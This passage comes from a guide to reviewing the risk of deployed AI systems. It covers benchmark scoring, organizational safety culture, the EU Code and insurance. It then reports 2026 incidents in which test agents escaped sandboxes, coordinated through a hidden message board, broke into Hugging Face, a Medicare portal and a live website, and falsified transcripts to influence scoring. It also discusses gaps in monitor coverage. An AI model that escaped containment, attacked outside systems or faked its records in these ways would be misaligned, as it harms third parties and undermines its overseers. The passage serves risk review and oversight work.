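The scores also fell by about 15 to 37 points when Emmerson and colleagues counted each model's worst response to an item instead of its average. Some of that drop comes from the calculation itself. A model that passed 90% of the time, independently, under each of five conditions would pass all five only 59% of the time, a drop of 31 points even though no condition exposed a particular weakness. The worst-case score is still the better guide to misuse, since an attacker can rephrase a request as often as the vendor allows.

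A reader can also change the grades by choosing how much a model's general capability counts against it. A model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets 90 if capability doesn't count, 60 if the two count equally, and 40 if only capability counts. None of these numbers is a probability of harm, so a score of 73 doesn't mean the model causes harm in 27% of cases.

Emmerson and colleagues say that their dashboard doesn't certify models as safe and isn't a complete measure of systemic risk. In a small survey, 20 of 21 users said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. A deployer's managers may also misunderstand what the score leaves out. The reviewer should use benchmark results to assess the capability link of a pathway, or to choose between two vendors' models, and should assess the other links using evidence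 from the site.

### Numbers or tiers

Murray and colleagues make a good case for estimating risk in numbers. A regulator can set a numerical limit and check it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Numbers also make disagreement visible, because two experts who both say "unlikely" may mean 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000. Numerical predictions are also easier to test. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and the damage doesn't change, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to refute.

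The argument for qualitative tiers is that many of the numbers in a quantitative estimate would be invented. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues considered calculating how strongly each test result supported DeepMind's claims, but instead used five verbal grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". The probabilities they needed were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and a precise figure would have hidden the main dispute, which was whether the tests measured the right thing. Tiers are also faster to use and can trigger an action directly. Bengio and colleagues note that frontier developers' safety frameworks mostly use tiers and typically have no explicit numerical limits for risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

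A workable compromise is to match the precision of each estimate to the evidence for that link. The utility can give a percentage for its dose cap, because an engineer can test the cap hundreds of times. For the rate of planted instructions, it should use a band spanning a factor of ten, such as once in 10 to once in 100 years, and carry both ends through the calculation. A bank with no accepted test for harmful manipulation should use a tier, give its reasons in writing, and describe what would move the risk into the next tier. It shouldn't then convert "low" to 1% to multiply it in a spreadsheet, because a later reader couldn't tell that guess from a measurement.

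## Assessing the institution's organizational exposure

An estimate of residual risk holds only as long as people keep the mitigations working. Suppose two water utilities run the same dosing agent behind the same dose cap, and a reviewer who tests both caps records the same residual risk. At the first utility, an operator who sees the agent behaving oddly can cut its access at once, and her manager thanks her even if it was a false alarm. At the second, an operator has to call a manager who loses part of a bonus with every alarm. If an engineer raises the cap for maintenance and forgets to lower it, someone at the first utility will probably mention it that week, but at the second it could stay raised for months.

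The review assesses the institution separately from the system. The main subject is the deployer, whose staff run the system every day, but the reviewer should also ask the vendor the same questions as far as access allows.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Safety researchers have long disagreed about how much a well-run institution can do to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that nobody can fully plan or foresee, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design.

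At the water utility, a technician might take a chlorine sensor offline for cleaning. The agent reads the missing value as zero and raises the dose. The second agent, which orders chlorine, responds to the higher forecast by bringing the next delivery forward. Everyone has followed their instructions, but the early delivery refills the tank and hides the overdose from the storekeeper, who would normally notice the level falling too fast.

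High-reliability researchers study organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that have run dangerous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the main habit of these organizations as a preoccupation with failure. Staff look for unlikely worst cases, study near misses and small anomalies, and practise for surprises. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, adds that such organizations value maintenance as much as novelty, spread responsibility for safety widely while making it clear who decides, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to assign blame.

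Perrow's supporters can object that researchers chose these organizations for their good records, which may be partly luck. The two sides also disagree about backups. A high-reliability organization adds overlapping checks so that one person can catch another's mistake, but each check is also a new part that can interact with the rest of the system, and staff may relax knowing it is there. Kroll and colleagues accept that redundancy brings coordination risks. Finally, the two sides disagree about learning. High-reliability methods need honest reports of mistakes, which people may not provide if they fear blame or a missed deadline.

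The two positions are more compatible than they sound. If good organization cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster in a century falls from 63% to about 10%. The accident would still be possible, as Perrow argues, even though the organization had removed most of the risk, as his opponents argue.

Perrow's theory is a reason to simplify the deployment and slow it down, for example by limiting how many commands the agent can send in an hour. High-reliability research suggests what a reviewer can look for in the people who run it. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the two when they advise organizations to focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes, since they cannot prevent every accident.

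They also warn that high-reliability practices are not a complete solution for AI. Engineers understand a reactor's physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. Experience also loses its value faster, because an operator may spend a year learning how the dosing agent behaves and the vendor can then replace the model with a week's notice.

### The Challenger launch

In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff, killing everyone on board. The immediate cause was a rubber seal that failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that cold could make the seals fail. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets advised against launching at such a low temperature, but managers overruled them.

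The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study Kroll and colleagues draw on, called the underlying process the *normalization of deviance*. An organization notices a fault, nothing terrible follows, and people gradually come to treat the fault as normal. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which must have been reassuring, but by the calculation the reviewer applies to clean tests, that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

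Challenger fits Perrow's theory poorly because the hazard was not an unforeseeable interaction. Kroll and colleagues argue that in many famous disasters, as in this one, someone knew about the danger, but social, political and economic pressures kept the organization from acting on it.

A schedule that an institution sets for itself can be as dangerous as pressure from a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Challenger disaster as an example of an accident without competitive pressure, since the space race had largely faded by then. Yet they also describe a launch culture that put keeping up the pace ahead of safety.

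The same could happen at the water utility, whose agent broke its approval rule in 3 of 40 trials. If the agent keeps breaking the rule during six months of live operation and nobody is hurt, the operators may start to call the fault "the usual overshoot". A reviewer who hears a nickname like that should ask when people stopped reporting the fault.

### Eight factors to examine

The table lists eight things about an institution that a reviewer can observe. The list combines ideas from the high-reliability literature, the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the EU Code, adapted to deployers. Nobody has tested the eight as a set.

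| Factor | Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | Can someone on duty stop the system at any hour without asking permission? | Staff rotas, access lists, an unannounced drill, and what happened to the last person who stopped something |
| Independence of the risk function | Can the person who assesses the risk delay a launch without losing pay or promotion? | Reporting lines, bonus terms, and past objections with their outcomes |
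| Near-miss reporting | Do staff report events that almost caused harm, and does anything change afterwards? | Reports compared with system logs, and the dates of repairs |
| Rehearsed incident response | Have the people who would respond to an incident practised together? | Drill records with times and faults found, and a working contact at the vendor |
| Staff able to oversee the system | Do the people watching it have the time, knowledge and information to catch a mistake? | Workload on each shift, a simulator test, and a day of manual operation |
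| Schedule and competitive pressure | What happens to safety work when a deadline is close? | The first and final versions of the test plan, and any launch that managers postponed |
| Information security | Could an intruder or a disgruntled employee take over the system? | An external security audit, and the time it takes to remove a former employee's access |
| Dependence on suppliers | Could the institution operate safely if a supplier failed or changed its product? | Contracts, notice periods, and a trial day without the supplier |

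Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways for AI developers to address these factors. A chief risk officer should review decisions to train a model or expand its use, so that they don't depend on the chief executive alone. An internal audit team should check whether risk management works and report directly to the board. Response plans should assign each person a role before an incident. A staged release expands access gradually, which lets the company fix faults before they reach many people. It also eases schedule pressure, because managers find it easier to delay a small expansion than a launch they have already announced.

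Smaller institutions can scale down most of this advice. A utility with 60 employees won't hire a chief risk officer, but its finance director could do the job as long as she doesn't also run the dosing project. The recommendation that at least 30% of a laboratory's research scientists should work on safety makes sense only for developers.

A job title is weak evidence of independence, though it can make a company look well governed on an organization chart. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a fictional company that hires a chief risk officer only to satisfy regulators. He warns twice that its safeguards are inadequate, the other executives overrule him both times, and he resigns under an agreement that forbids him to criticize the company.

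Kroll and colleagues describe a subtler failure at Silicon Valley Bank. A stress test by the bank's risk department showed that rising interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds, and the department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. A reviewer should ask whether anyone changed a test or a threshold soon after a bad result.

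The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A site with no near-miss reports may be very safe, or its staff may have stopped writing them. Comparing the reports with the system's logs can help the reviewer tell which. If the utility's controller logged 30 dangerous commands that operators reversed last quarter, and the near-miss register contains 2, staff reported about 7% of them. A rise in reports after the reviewer's visit could then mean that staff are reporting more of the near misses that occur.

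Kroll and colleagues warn that people make poor backups for automation, because someone who only watches a system becomes complacent and loses track of what it is doing. If an accident follows, that person may also take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer should ask what the operator on duty could have seen and done in the time available.

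### What the EU Code asks of providers

Commitment 8 of the EU Code, in the text that Future of Life Institute reproduces, covers the provider's allocation of responsibilities, the resources for carrying them out, and its risk culture. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that fulfils the measure if it is appropriate to the risk. This division of responsibilities is also useful for deployers, and the right-hand column shows one way the water utility could apply it.

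| Responsibility | Holder under the Code | Possible holder at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A board committee or another independent body | The board's audit committee |
| Ownership of the risk | The executives who run the business that creates it | The operations director |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run that business | The finance director |
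| Assurance that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | The internal auditor |

Risk ownership and monitoring have to be separate. The operations director should own the risk because she can change the system, and for the same reason she shouldn't monitor whether the changes are adequate. Smaller providers may use simpler arrangements.

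Measure 8.2 requires resources that match the risk, including staff, money, information and computing power. A reviewer can test access to information in a few minutes by asking the person responsible for monitoring to open last month's incident log. If they have to request it from the team they monitor, they don't have the information they need.

Measure 8.3 asks providers to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators:

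- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff;
- people can discuss and challenge decisions about risk;
- incentives and independence discourage staff from taking excessive risks or shading their assessments;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework;
- staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
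- the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year;
- nobody retaliates against a person who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The Code sets no threshold for any of these, such as the share of staff who must feel comfortable. Some are much easier to satisfy than others. A single email can meet the requirement for an annual notice. Since no policy document can show that retaliation hasn't occurred, the reviewer could look at what happened to the last five people who raised a serious concern, including whether they still work there.

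### Gathering the evidence

Documents are the easiest source to consult, and they show how the institution is supposed to work. The reviewer should read the organization chart, bonus terms, contracts, incident reports and minutes of the meetings that approved the deployment. Minutes are more revealing than policies because they may record who objected and what happened next.

Confidential interviews help show whether people follow the documents. Questions about events work better than questions about attitudes. Almost everyone will agree that safety is a priority, but an operator who describes the last time she overrode the agent will also mention how long it took, whom she called and what they said. The reviewer should talk to night staff and contractors as well as managers, and interview them without their supervisors present.

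Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small institution. The utility has only six operators, so a finding that "one operator fears retaliation" could quickly identify the person. Someone from outside should do the interviews, combine the operators' answers with those of the maintenance staff, and report only what at least two people said or a document confirms.

Drills show what people do under pressure. The reviewer could have a junior operator call for a stop during a simulated fault at 3 a.m. and see whether the senior staff support her. The drill should include the call to the vendor. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Both periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a utility that doesn't know whom to call could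 delay the report.

A sample of past decisions shows how the institution behaved when no reviewer was watching. The reviewer should choose the cases at random, since managers will offer their best examples. If managers dismissed a warning without a recorded reason in 10% of decisions, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one such case. For each case, the reviewer traces the warning from the person who raised it to the person who made the decision, and notes what changed and how long it took.

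### Rating without false precision

A score such as 6.8 out of 10 for "safety culture" would imply a precision that nobody has. The reviewer can instead give each factor one of four findings:

- **sound**, if the reviewer saw the arrangement work;
- **weak**, if it exists but has a gap that could matter;
- **failing**, if it is missing or broke down when the reviewer examined it;
- **not established**, if the evidence is insufficient, including when the institution refused access.

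Each finding needs a sentence of explanation, the date of the evidence and a list of the pathways it affects. As with the pathways, two people should do the rating separately and record any disagreement.

The reviewer should not average the findings, because an average can hide a serious weakness. An institution with seven sound factors would have an excellent average even if nobody could stop the system at night. The reviewer also shouldn't multiply the residual risk by an invented "culture factor", because a weakness often has a specific effect that the estimate can include directly. The utility's estimate, for example, already includes the effect of nobody stopping an overdose at night, so a further penalty for the same gap would count it twice.

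Other weaknesses affect more than one mitigation. If staff rarely report near misses, the institution will be slow to notice when a filter, an alarm or a cap stops working. The reviewer can't quantify this effect, but can schedule an earlier next check for every verified mitigation.

### Whether such ratings predict accidents

A rating is useful for prediction only if poorly rated institutions later have more or worse accidents. The closest evidence concerns *safety climate*, workers' beliefs about how seriously their organization takes safety. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and compare the answers with injury records. In industries such as construction and manufacturing, workplaces that score better tend to have fewer injuries.

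This supports asking staff about safety, but not using their answers to forecast what will happen at one site. Even a correlation of −0.3 would account for only 9% of the variation in injury rates. Accidents may also explain some of the relationship, because people who have just seen one think less of their employer's safety.

Ordinary injuries may be a poor guide to catastrophes, too. A utility can repair every loose stair and still leave its dose cap unchecked. Researchers can't easily test the link to catastrophes because they are so rare. If 100 similar utilities each faced a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a mass overdose, they would have about one between them in ten years, which is too few to show whether well-rated utilities are safer than badly rated ones.

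The evidence is better for some specific practices. Kroll and colleagues report that certain team training can substantially improve safety by helping operators overcome hierarchy and share an understanding of what the system is doing. Reviewers therefore have reason to check whether a junior operator can contradict a senior one, though the training studies don't validate a rating of the whole institution.

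No comparable test appears to exist for institutions that deploy AI. Audits of organizational safety are still uncommon in the AI industry, so researchers have few ratings to compare with later accidents. The agent incidents of 2026 have no comparison group. For now, a reviewer can check the ratings against events that are more frequent than accidents. If the factors rated "failing" don't lead to slower drills, repeated faults or more unreported near misses over the following year, the ratings are probably measuring the wrong things.

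### The objection that culture is not a tool

Kroll and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey, who warned that engineers tend to treat culture as something an organization can install, like an operating system. In their view, a culture grows out of an organization's history and how power is distributed within it. It affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but it doesn't carry out those actions. An institution could therefore adopt every practice on a list and be no safer.

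An organization that wants more criticism may appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that an assigned devil's advocate has limited effect when the dissent isn't authentic or when others see it as a formality. A critic who lacks information, independence, protection or influence can make a decision look well examined without changing it.

Kroll and colleagues also distinguish between letting people raise a concern and acting on it. An airline's culture may allow a junior pilot to override a captain, but the override will hold only if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money to avoid a disaster. If managers reconsider each time whether to accept that loss, they may keep to the schedule despite the concern.

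The objection counts against giving culture a single grade and against using such a grade as a target. If the utility's managers earned bonuses for good survey results, the results would soon improve, whether or not safety did. The objection also counts against several of the Code's indicators, which a company can meet by sending messages and publishing policies.

This criticism is less damaging to findings of fact about particular arrangements, such as whether the night operator can cut the agent's access or how many warnings led to a change last year. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend senior roles for safety staff, traceable processes and self-critical reviews after near misses, which they say can improve safety but never "solve" it. The review can therefore report what the institution did on a given date without claiming to have measured its culture.

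Kroll and colleagues agree with much of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise about organizations, even though they reject the concern with existential risk from future AI systems. The agreement is encouraging because it doesn't depend on how dangerous one thinks AI will become. But both papers rely on the same research into high-reliability organizations, so their findings aren't independent.

### How AI developers score

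When a deployer's vendor is a large AI developer, the reviewer may have little evidence beyond published documents. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers' safety frameworks, including their risk governance. The median score was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

| What the framework should describe | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | 75% (six companies) | 10 of the 12 scored at least 50%. |
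| A management committee for risk | 90% (G42) | The median was 0%. |
| An executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | The median was 0%. |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0%. |
| A board committee that oversees risk | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less. |
| Risk culture in daily work | 75% (Nvidia) | Eight scored 10% or less. |
| Protection for people who speak up | 90% (Anthropic and G42) | Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and most others scored low. |

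Most frameworks explain how the company decides whether to go ahead. Far fewer describe anyone whose job is to object or to check the decision afterwards. Where such a body exists, it may not make the final decision. For example, OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group but only 50% for the ability to challenge management, because its leaders can decide without the group.

A company that copied the best governance provisions from its competitors would score 75%, compared with the median of 20%. That is the widest gap in any of the four areas that Stelling and colleagues graded. They suggest that companies could adopt many of these practices from banking, aviation and nuclear power, where risk committees and internal audit are long established. If so, the low scores mainly reflect a failure to adopt known methods, although the grades cover only what companies publish.

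The scores for culture are the least informative, because a framework can only contain a company's statements about its culture. xAI received 50% for "tone from the top" partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". Nvidia's 75% for risk culture has more support, including commitments to hold regular safety drills and to interview engineers about early signs of risk. Frameworks also change, and Anthropic has replaced its own since it was scored. A reviewer can use the table to choose questions for a vendor, such as when it last held one of its promised drills.

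### The institution's own losses

In business, "exposure" also means the loss that the institution itself would bear. This loss affects how hard the institution tries to prevent an accident and whether it could compensate the victims, but it doesn't measure societal harm.

Suppose the chlorine overdose injures 200 residents and each is owed $1 million. The utility has $50 million of insurance and $30 million in reserves. The remaining $120 million falls on the residents, their health insurers or the taxpayer. The utility can't lose more than it has, so a decision based only on its own finances would undervalue the dose cap.

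The insurance may also cover less than the utility thinks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover the loss in 243 of these and excluded it in 91. The other 127 were "silent", meaning an older policy neither expressly covered the loss nor excluded it, so payment would depend on disputed wording.

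Leung and colleagues, who work at the company AIFT, coded public descriptions rather than the contracts themselves, so their figures probably overstate how much insurers would pay. They call their count of covered threats an upper bound. The sums are also small by the standards of this review, since one of the larger products on their list offers $50 million, or 5% of the billion-dollar statutory threshold.

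The biggest gap in insurance coverage is for failures of a widely used model. Insurance works when losses are mostly independent, so that premiums from many customers pay the claims of a few. But a faulty update from one vendor could produce claims from thousands of customers in the same week. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers losses accumulating across customers in this way, although a single customer might still have a claim under its own policy.

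They also argue that some threats call for better controls before insurance. If an agent can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders, instructions hidden in that content can make it leak the data. The reliable remedy is to remove one of those three capabilities. A reviewer should therefore ask to see the policy and its exclusions but shouldn't list insurance as a mitigation, since it doesn't make the overdose less likely or reduce the number of people injured.

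Company reports to investors are another way to see how an institution understands its exposure. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) is based on a search of more than 30,000 annual reports that US public companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

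The increase shows that more companies see AI as a risk to themselves, which is what the law requires them to report. They mentioned legal and competitive risks most often, and increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures. In the 2024 reports, companies' risk sections averaged only 2.7 distinct sentences about AI. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that many of the disclosures were generic or gave little detail about mitigation.

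A filing like this can't show that a deployment is safe, but companies have reason to write it carefully because false or incomplete statements can lead to penalties. The reviewer can compare it with the institution's internal list of risks and the interviews. If the company warns investors that its AI system could fail and the operations director has never heard of the warning, the reviewer should find out who wrote it and why it never reached her.

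## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about institutions

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that agents running on their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, mostly during tests. These cases allow a rough check of the review, because the public record shows some of what each institution believed was in place and when it learned otherwise.

### The Hugging Face breach

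In July, OpenAI tested how well several models could find and exploit software flaws, without its usual safeguards so that it could measure their full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but agents found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers also use.

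OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had tested the sandbox and believed it was secure. In the review's terms, the sandbox would have counted as "tested" until late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents were on the internet against the rules. Its rating should have dropped at once, because a mitigation that fails gets no credit. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the dates of this warning and the later ones.

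| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees the message board and the forbidden internet access. | The significance doesn't reach the leaders who later handle the July incident. |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity, which responders trace to a cybersecurity test. | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of an internal service. | They take the service offline and make repairs. Tests resume on 7 July. |
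| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an intruder has broken in. | The next day, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity. | OpenAI begins stopping the tests. On 20 July it connects them to the breach and tells Hugging Face. |

The agents regained internet access a day after the tests resumed, and they compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

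The review's question about near misses would probably have revealed the main weakness. A reviewer who asked in June for the latest case of an agent breaking a restriction, and then traced who had heard about it, could have found that the May warning had stalled. The incident also shows a gap in the deployment record, which names who can stop a system but not who can approve a restart. The people who restarted the tests on 7 July had fixed the faults they knew about but did not understand that agents had been sharing ways around the restrictions for weeks.

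The second weakness was in monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. If a reviewer had asked whether OpenAI monitored its agents, the answer could truthfully have been yes. To find the gap, the reviewer would have needed to ask about each environment separately, just as asking about each shift at the water utility revealed that it had no emergency cut-off at night.

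OpenAI estimates that the monitors it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible but needs an independent check. OpenAI used what it had learned about the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective analysis, so they should do well on that incident.

METR also found that the agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries, all small in scale. A mitigation should therefore count as "operating" only if its logs come from a system that the agent cannot write to.

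### Anthropic and the shared testing company

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reported that six runs had gained unauthorized access, four of them to the same organization. The incidents had happened since April, and Anthropic, which disclosed them on 30 July, had apparently not known for up to three months that its models had attacked anyone.

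The models were doing an exercise called "capture the flag", in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. Anthropic ran these tests with Irregular, an outside testing company. A misunderstanding between the two left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One of the review's screening questions is whether a test version has a route to live systems or the internet. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would have answered this within minutes. Reading the contract might not have, since each company can hold documents that match its own understanding.

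Watching the agents would have been a much worse check. Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, so someone who observed 300 typical runs would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing one. A reviewer could have found the faulty connection whether or not an agent used it.

Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at three developers involved the same testing company. If so, the company may be a common cause, and no customer could have discovered this by reviewing only its own tests. But the company does not explain the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI ran those tests in its own research environment. A deployer that uses an outside tester should have a contract requiring the tester to report any isolation failure at another customer, without naming that customer.

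### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

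Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament on 23 November:

- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a retrospective review of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff noticed the email.
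- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister during those 29 days, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much earlier.

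The EU Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach didn't apply in Australia, which had no equivalent rule. If the EU limit had applied and this breach counted as serious, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome such a rule and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

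As part of the review, a reviewer could have asked OpenAI who decides whether to notify an outside victim, how soon, and through which contact. A harmless test message to Services Australia's public inbox would have shown how long an urgent warning could wait there. The water utility should run the same test on its own inbox, because someone else's agent could also harm it.

### Agents with impossible tasks

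In October, the research company Trajectory Labs studied how agents behave when they cannot succeed. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrator credentials and private records. The researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents returned to the real one. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

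Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not independently confirm this. Whichever model it was, Trajectory Labs was the deployer, so a review would have examined its test environment and instructions. The researchers evidently expected the local copy to keep the agents away from the real site. Epoch AI detected the suspicious activity itself, much as Hugging Face had in July. A reviewer could have asked Trajectory Labs whether the agents could still reach the live site and how the researchers would stop all 40 at once.

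The same trigger appears in the other OpenAI cases. Before the Hugging Face breach, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The Medicare agent also turned to the portal after failing to get data elsewhere.

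These cases suggest that reviewers screening for loss of control should also ask what the system does when it cannot complete its task. At the water utility, a tester could disable the dosing pump in a simulator and tell the agent to raise the chlorine level. A safe agent would report the fault and stop. A few incidents chosen in hindsight cannot show how often impossible tasks cause break-ins, but the test takes so little effort that it is worth running anyway.

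### What the mitigations were holding back

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. Most of these agents ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, so their behavior is better evidence of inherent risk than of residual risk.

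A tester has to repeat the runs with the mitigations switched on to learn how much they prevent. OpenAI did something similar in preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face breach. It found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

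This is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered, though it comes from the company that makes them. Relying on them alone would still be unwise. If a hundredfold reduction had applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and one agent's discovery could spread to the others through the message board. The deployment record should therefore include the number of agents running at once as well as the number of users.

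When developers remove a model's safeguards for a test, the sandbox has to prevent any harm those safeguards would have prevented. A reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence that the sandbox works than they would if it held the customer's version.

### How the institutions responded

OpenAI's containment took at least ten days. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, and by 23 July staff had reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down. But on 29 July they found another version of the model still running. A rehearsal of finding and stopping every copy might have exposed that problem before the emergency.

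The company then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. In late September, Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that the company had since paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July.

The company gave something up to take these measures, which makes them better evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy would be. The second pause may mean that the first round of fixes was inadequate, or that the company had become quicker to stop. To tell which, a reviewer would need to compare how long each problem lasted before someone acted.

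OpenAI's most useful procedural change is that responders to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would be expected to pause a test if they were unsure. A deployer can adopt the same rule without buying software, but should test it in a drill, since staff who expect criticism for a needless pause may become too quick to call an alert false.

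Anthropic searched its records and disclosed what it found within nine days of OpenAI's announcement, without pressure from an outside victim. It also temporarily halted some training, strengthened its security procedures and made organizational changes, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's international incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

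OpenAI gave outside investigators more access. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data and shared over a thousand transcripts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR acknowledges that, while editing, it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. Most importantly for a review of the institution, OpenAI's own investigation process and planned fixes were out of scope. The outside evidence therefore covers what the agents did, but the account of how staff handled the warnings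 comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

In Australia, several public bodies examined the Medicare breach:

- A parliamentary committee recommended in October that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).
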